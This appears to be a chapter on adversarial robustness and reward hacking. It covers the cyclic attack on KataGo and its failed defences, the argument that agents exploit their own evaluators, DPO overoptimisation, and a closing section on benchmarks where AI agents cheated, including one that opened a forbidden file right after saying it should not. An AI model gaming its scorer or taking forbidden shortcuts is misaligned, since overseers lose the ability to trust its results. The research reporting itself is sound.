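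The resulting strategy is called the *cyclic attack*. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually occupies the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it, as an amateur would, but it usually fails to do so in time and loses the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

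At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games. That result is from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later revised this to 10%.

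The adversary is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat. The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

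The weakness also exists in other superhuman Go programs. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had played in training. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

KataGo trains by playing against copies of itself. Each copy plays to win, but both have the same habits and blind spots, so self-play is a less thorough form of adversarial training than it might seem. Idealised versions of self-play do converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

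David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks that rings are so rare in self-play that the network never gets enough examples, and that its knowledge of ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also come in an enormous number of varieties, differing in size, in the number of empty points next to them, in whether the group inside could survive, and in whether the ring is in a race with another group. Wu expects the network to have many separate flaws across these cases. An adversary that finds one flaw has little reason to look for others, so each attack reveals only a small part of the problem.

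### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness, and attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries.

#### Hand-made positions

Since December 2022, Wu has started about 0.1% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

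Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. Both still lost to new versions of the cyclic attack. Another adversary exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo lets it capture two stones for nothing. KataGo would need to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and a group that had seemed dead comes back to life. Wu found that changing the rule didn't change the network's outputs for these positions. The rule almost never matters in other positions, which is probably why the network hadn't learned when it does.

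#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues started with the original KataGo network and cyclic adversary, and trained them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, as long as it used a moderate amount of search. It could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But the next adversary found another variety of ring, often differing only slightly in the group inside it. People find all these varieties about equally easy to defend against. The final defender was also worse at ordinary Go than the original network, losing 66% of games to it when both used 4,096 visits.

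#### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own self-play games.

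With enough search, the program played at the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' website, the professional who beat it had steered the game into a complicated corner pattern that was a known weakness of earlier programs. He agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch and lost.

The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games without any further training. After training against it, an adversary won 78%.

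#### Results

The table gives the share of games each adversary won, by the number of visits the defender used per move. The last column compares the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the defender's.

| Defence | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
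| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic, from an early non-cyclic adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic, from the original adversary | 91% | – | – | 9% |
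| Vision transformer | New cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability, but the attack took a lot of compute relative to the transformer's training. The transformer had only about a fortieth of the original KataGo network's training, which is why the last figure is so large. Even the extra training against the transformer took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer itself. A larger transformer with much more training might do better, which Tseng and colleagues don't rule out. They also cite a separate 2024 project in which a network combining convolutional and transformer designs resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not completely.

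All three defended programs fail a standard that Tseng and colleagues call *human robustness*. A program meets it if there is no point in the game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a much better result. These programs fail because an amateur could refute the attacks almost every time.

Defending against any one fixed attack, however, took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. If researchers could find many different attacks quickly, they might be able to train against enough of them to cover the remaining flaws.

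*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a possible step in that direction. Its method, MADRID, searches for game settings in which a policy does badly, without training an opponent. It may find settings that no opponent could bring about, but that matters less for building a training set than for estimating the danger.

### How far extra search helps

A program can use search to check an estimate by playing out what might happen next. Increasing the search from 4,096 visits to 65,536 reduced the adversary's win rate from 65% to 27% in one case, from 75% to 56% in another and from 59% to 42% in a third. Additional search weakened some attacks much more. One adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

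Extra search makes any Go program stronger, so Tseng and colleagues compared how much it helped each defended program against adversaries with how much it helped against a copy of the same program whose search stayed fixed. Every defended program improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against its copy.

The number of moves before a mistake shows probably explains much of the difference between attacks. According to Wu, the two-stone gift goes wrong within two or three moves, so a search can find the problem fairly easily. Rings take much longer. In one game against the transformer, the ring closed at move 248, was doomed by move 283 and left the board only at move 335. A search that stops earlier has to rely on the network's estimate of the position it reaches, and that estimate is wrong.

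### Equal in a match, unequal against a trained opponent

KataGo's record against other strong players gave no hint of this weakness. The same can happen in a far simpler game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random, but loses every round to someone who always chooses paper. *Exploitability* measures this kind of weakness:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu} v(\pi,\mu)$$

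Here $v(\pi,\mu)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$, and $v^*$ is the result that a perfect player can guarantee. An opponent that achieves the minimum is a *best response*. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, $v^*$ is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

Testing a policy against a nearly perfect player can miss most of the policy's weakness, because a perfect player protects itself but doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly unexploitable strategy won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak agent.

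In larger games nobody can calculate the best response, so researchers train an opponent and see how much it wins. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, did this for a card game with hidden hands. The competition champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't look ahead. Rubin's agent samples possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards and chooses the turn that works best on average.

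Rubin's search agent won 50.5% of games against ByteRL with no special knowledge of its opponent's deck, so the two were about equally strong. Rubin then trained opponents against fixed copies of each agent. The opponent trained against ByteRL eventually won 90.1% of its games, while those trained against two versions of the search agent won 61.9% and 69.3%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the search agent knew its opponent's deck during these attacks. That knowledge also helps it against ByteRL, where it wins 59.6% of games. The advantage seems too small to explain the whole gap of 21 to 28 points, but Rubin ran each attack only once. He also didn't attack the version that played under the competition's time limit.

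A trained opponent can reveal a weakness but can't show that none exists. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their chess program, they found exploits in an early version but not in later ones. They suspect the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. A better attacker might also win more than the 61.9% in Rubin's experiment.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

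These attacks expose a gap in the remedies that keep an agent near its training data. A support constraint or a penalty on KL divergence limits what the policy does in each situation. In a game, the situations also depend on the opponent. If $\mu$ is the opponent's policy, the probability of a particular course of play from a given start is

$$P = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mu(b_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

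and the designers control only $\pi$.

Suppose a policy misjudges a position that arises after ten particular moves by each player. The policy makes each of its ten moves 80% of the time, but its opponents in training made each of theirs only 10% of the time. Against those opponents, the position comes up about once in 93 billion games, so the policy almost certainly never trained on it. An adversary that always makes its ten moves reaches the position in 11% of games. The policy hasn't changed, so its KL divergence from the trained policy is zero, and a support constraint would have allowed every move it made.

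Nobody has tested such constraints against the cyclic attack, but they seem unlikely to help, because surrounding an enemy group is normal in Go. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the states a policy visits comes closer to addressing the problem, but it applies during training, and the policy meets the opponent only afterwards.

Designers could instead try to detect unfamiliar situations as they arise. This may be feasible, because Gleave and colleagues found that activity inside the victim's network was clearly different when it faced their adversaries than when it faced ordinary opponents. The policy then needs a safe way to respond. Ignoring the opponent worked well against the adversary on the ground, but it made the runner much worse against a normal blocker. A Go program has to keep playing whatever the position, but the broadband company's chatbot can pass the conversation to a member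 of staff if a customer leads it through a strange series of complaints towards a refund.

The company can also change the chatbot after release. All the attacks above relied on the victim staying fixed while the adversary trained, often for millions of games. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning. This would work best where the defender can observe the attempts. An attacker with a copy of the policy, which anyone can get for KataGo, can develop the attack in private and use it only once it works.

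## Can an agent be designed not to search for its evaluator's errors?

Designers have little control over who attacks a policy after its release, but they decide how the agent chooses its actions. In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that many proposals for safe AI create an agent that attacks its own evaluator by searching for errors. They thought designers should build agents that have no reason to do this, instead of looking for an evaluator that can withstand it.

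### The child who wants approval

Turner and Baker criticise a design with two parts: an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them. In their main example, the designers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in giving the actor the aim they intended, which is to find the plan with the highest grade. This actor doesn't aim to make diamonds, so if a plan would produce none but make the grader predict a trillion, the actor prefers it to any plan that would produce diamonds but get a lower grade.

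They illustrate the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and in the other, she makes him care about working hard. At first both boys behave the same way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, overrates any plan that keeps her son near the teacher. The boy who wants her approval starts spending time in the gym. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover that a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work would have no reason to draw the pattern, because scribbling isn't hard work.

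The argument applies whatever the grader measures. Turner and Baker expect the same failure if the goal is to plant flowers or pet dogs, and they take this as a sign that the fault lies in the design. They think that even if the grader were a group of people who considered each plan for 5,000 years, some possible plans would impair the group's judgement. By his own subjective estimate, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

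He allows that the problem should be mild if the agent has only a few possible actions, and that it disappears if the grader gives the maximum score to one particular plan and zero to everything else. But the designers must then already know the plan they want, and the argument concerns agents that are supposed to find plans their designers could not have written.

### Using a grader in training

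Turner and Baker don't object to using graders in training. A chatbot can go through RLHF without learning that its reward model exists, let alone trying to score well on it. Similarly, GPT-3 was trained extensively to predict text but shows no sign of seeking out text that is easy to predict. Turner and Baker would therefore accept a grader that teaches an agent to value diamonds, as long as the finished agent doesn't choose plans in order to get high grades.

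This removes the agent's own search, but training also searches for high scores, and most of the failures in earlier experiments came from that search. The policy that learned to promise a solution and then stop didn't need any aim concerning its reward model. DDPG's policy network doesn't search when it acts, yet it chose overrated actions because training had adjusted it to follow the gradient of $Q$. Similarly, if the mother praises her son whenever he is near the gym teacher, he may come to value the gym for its own sake.

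Designers who follow Turner and Baker's advice therefore still need protection during training. But they avoid the problem Jenner worries about, in which an agent's planning leads it directly to its reward model's errors.

It is also uncertain whether training would produce the second kind of agent. As long as the grader is right, an agent that wants high grades and an agent that wants diamonds behave identically, so the training data don't favour either. Turner has described in detail how a child who values hard work might think, but he calls the story speculative. He has also suggested a way to train an agent to value diamonds, but says only that he sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

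### Does a planner with good values still maximise an estimate?

Any agent that compares plans must estimate which is better, and its estimate can be wrong too. This was the central issue in a forum debate about whether safety properties must be adversarially robust. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had argued that rough stand-ins for what people want fail when an AI optimises them hard. A sceptic asked who the attacker would be, since an AI that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe.

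One participant answered that the attacker is the agent's planner, which searches for the action whose predicted outcome scores highest on the agent's learned evaluator, a value network. This search will favour any outcome that the network greatly overrates, even though no part of the agent is hostile.

A critic on Turner's side replied that an agent uses its planner for particular goals, such as finding a route or getting promoted, and doesn't normally use it to search for whatever its value network would rate highest. The two tested this idea on an imaginary agent whose value network can't distinguish diamonds from fakes that are much easier to make. The critic expected the agent to make diamonds anyway, because making fakes takes different steps and training had rewarded thoughts about how diamonds form, never thoughts about what the agent might mistake for a diamond.

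The defender of robustness thought an intelligent agent would find the fakes, because capable minds find new ways to satisfy their values, and by this agent's values a fake diamond is as good as a real one. For example, a person who cares about saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, although nothing in that person's past rewarded such a plan.

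That reply is hard to dismiss, but it describes an agent with slightly wrong values, which is a different problem from an agent that cares about its score. An agent that treats the score only as evidence of how many diamonds a plan would produce has reason to check a strange plan with an astonishingly high score, much as in Smith and Winkler's correction, whereas an agent that cares only about the score does not.

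Both sides agreed that an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest score needs a robust evaluator. The critic thought competent agents won't work this way because it would take far too much computation. But Q-learning already chooses the highest-valued action it can find, and when trained on fixed datasets, it failed much as one would expect of an agent whose evaluator isn't robust.

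Other participants pointed out that people's values are not adversarially robust either. A clever enough manipulator can probably talk anyone into something, but people mostly manage because they don't search for the argument most likely to fool them. The human example shows that an agent can function without a perfect evaluator. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that consider far more plans than a person can and may have nobody to talk them out of a bad one.

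### What it costs to search less

Turner thinks a sensible agent would not examine most possible plans, because examining them all wastes computation and exposes the agent to the ones that would fool it. The critic in the forum debate made a similar point about generated pictures of faces. If you generated 10,000 of them and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, you would probably still have five faces, but an unrestricted search over pixels for the highest score would find something much stranger.

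This was a prediction, and Gao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. All of their best-of-n candidates came from an ordinary language model, yet the true score eventually fell. Ordinary candidates probably slow the decline but don't prevent it.

How much an agent loses by stopping its search early depends on how much better the best plans are than good ones. Suppose the agent can judge plans perfectly. If their values are normally distributed, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. If the chance that a plan's value exceeds $x$ is instead $1/x^3$, the best of 100 is worth 6.3 on average and the best of a million 135. The normal distribution may fit replies about a router, while scientific research may be closer to the second case, since a few ideas are worth far more than all the others. A company that limited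 its agent to 100 ideas would then have trouble competing with one that didn't, at least until the rival's evaluator failed.

An agent that proposes better plans needs to examine fewer of them, just as a chess master considers only a handful of moves. But if the agent learns to propose plans from a grader, the grader's errors can shape its proposals. The search then happens during training instead of planning. This is still an improvement if people can inspect what training produces before the agent acts on it.

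### Ability and incentive

Training schemes differ in how much they push a system to exploit another model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares several schemes on this basis. The *main system* is the one that will act in the world, and a *helper* is a model, such as a reward model, that designers use to train or check it.

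| Training scheme | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

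FAR.AI describes the ratings as subjective. The main system's ability to exploit the helper's errors depends on its computing power and how much information it has about the helper. Its incentive to do so is high when training maximises the helper's output. This applies to RLHF and to *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, for example by debating each other.

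Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded behaviour, so there is no score to inflate, but performance levels off at around human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed that level. A model that imitates people breaks a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of itself, a new model is trained on the combined answers, and the process repeats. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would mislead its copies. However, it also has inside information about their weaknesses, which is why its row in the table says "high", and one misleading answer could spread to the other copies.

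Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, noted an exception for imitation. If a system can act in the world and is rewarded for matching what a person would do, it could imitate people better by installing surveillance or making them more predictable. This can't raise its reward if training uses a fixed set of recordings.

An auditing tool is low-risk only while its verdict isn't used in training. FAR.AI warns that using the tool to decide when to stop a run or which settings to change still creates some optimization pressure against it. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor affects training much more directly, because its output multiplies the reward. By FAR.AI's reasoning it belongs in the top row, however well it performed in their experiments.

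The ratings fit the evidence from reward models reasonably well, but a designer can't use them to work out how much safer one scheme is than another. FAR.AI also gave a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will do so afterwards and 35% that they never will. (It counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.) It was therefore most interested in schemes that still work when the helper is vulnerable.

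### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In an online discussion of FAR.AI's comparison, one participant said that DPO should completely resolve the concern about robustness in RLHF. Another suspected that DPO only moved the problem from an explicit reward model to an implicit one, and suggested measuring this as Gao and colleagues had done for RLHF.

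DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log C(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss, where the constant $C(x)$ cancels, gives DPO's loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

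As before, $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the one it rejected. The language model now serves as its own reward model, and its implicit reward for a reply depends on how much training has raised or lowered that reply's probability. Training uses only the recorded comparisons, so the model doesn't have to generate replies for scoring.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with other functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

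All three methods showed overoptimisation: as the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed large departures, performance usually peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve, the shape they had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. The data therefore do not show which formula is right.

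DPO never looks for replies that a reward model overrates, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to an objective that leaves too much undetermined. The broadband chatbot shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge preferred the question about the router's lights to the refund, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Policy | Question about the lights | Restart | Refund | DPO loss |
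|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 |
| After training, version A | 66% | 30% | 4% | 0.31 |
| After training, version B | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.18 |

Version B has the lower loss, although the preferred reply is only half as likely as before. Most of its probability has gone to the advice to restart, which the judge never compared with anything. That is harmless here, but a real language model could shift the probability to any text. Some of this shift may be necessary. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as the preferred replies in the data became less likely, and got worse only later.

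An engineer would have trouble predicting the decline. With DPO and SLiC, the quality of a model's summaries had little or no relation to its training loss or to how accurately its implicit reward separated preferred from rejected replies. Correcting for the bias towards long replies didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The second participant's suspicion was right, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

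### Rewards from a program

Designers can also replace the reward model with an ordinary program that compares an answer with the correct one or runs tests on a piece of code. Such a program has no extrapolation error because it isn't trained, but it may have loopholes if its author specified the wrong thing to measure. If the broadband company rewards its chatbot whenever a complaint closes within a day and the customer doesn't write again, the chatbot can close every complaint immediately and make itself hard to contact.

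In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often current AI agents take such shortcuts. They gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and board games, and planted clues that led to forbidden help, such as another candidate's answer. Cheating scores, averaged over the categories, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step. The benchmark covers only planted opportunities to cheat, and some of its tasks can't be completed honestly. For example, the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces. The benchmark also tests finished agents, so it doesn't show how they came to cheat or whether training on programmatic rewards caused it.

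Some of the results bear on Turner and Baker's two children. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 74.9% to 58.9%. An agent that cared only about its grade would have no reason to obey, unless it took the warning as a sign that someone was watching. Fear of a test doesn't seem to explain much, since agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of cases and the others in 62.3%. That comparison is imperfect because finding the planted clue gives an agent more chance both to cheat and to become suspicious. GPT-6 Astra, at least, seems to give a lot of weight to its user's explicit requests.

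METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand its scorer. Agents that take an interest in how they are scored are therefore no longer just hypothetical, and it is harder to assume that an agent won't look for its reward model's errors unless told to. The finding doesn't show that the agents found errors in a learned evaluator, or that they cared about high scores for their own sake, since an agent may also study a scorer to find out what the task requires.
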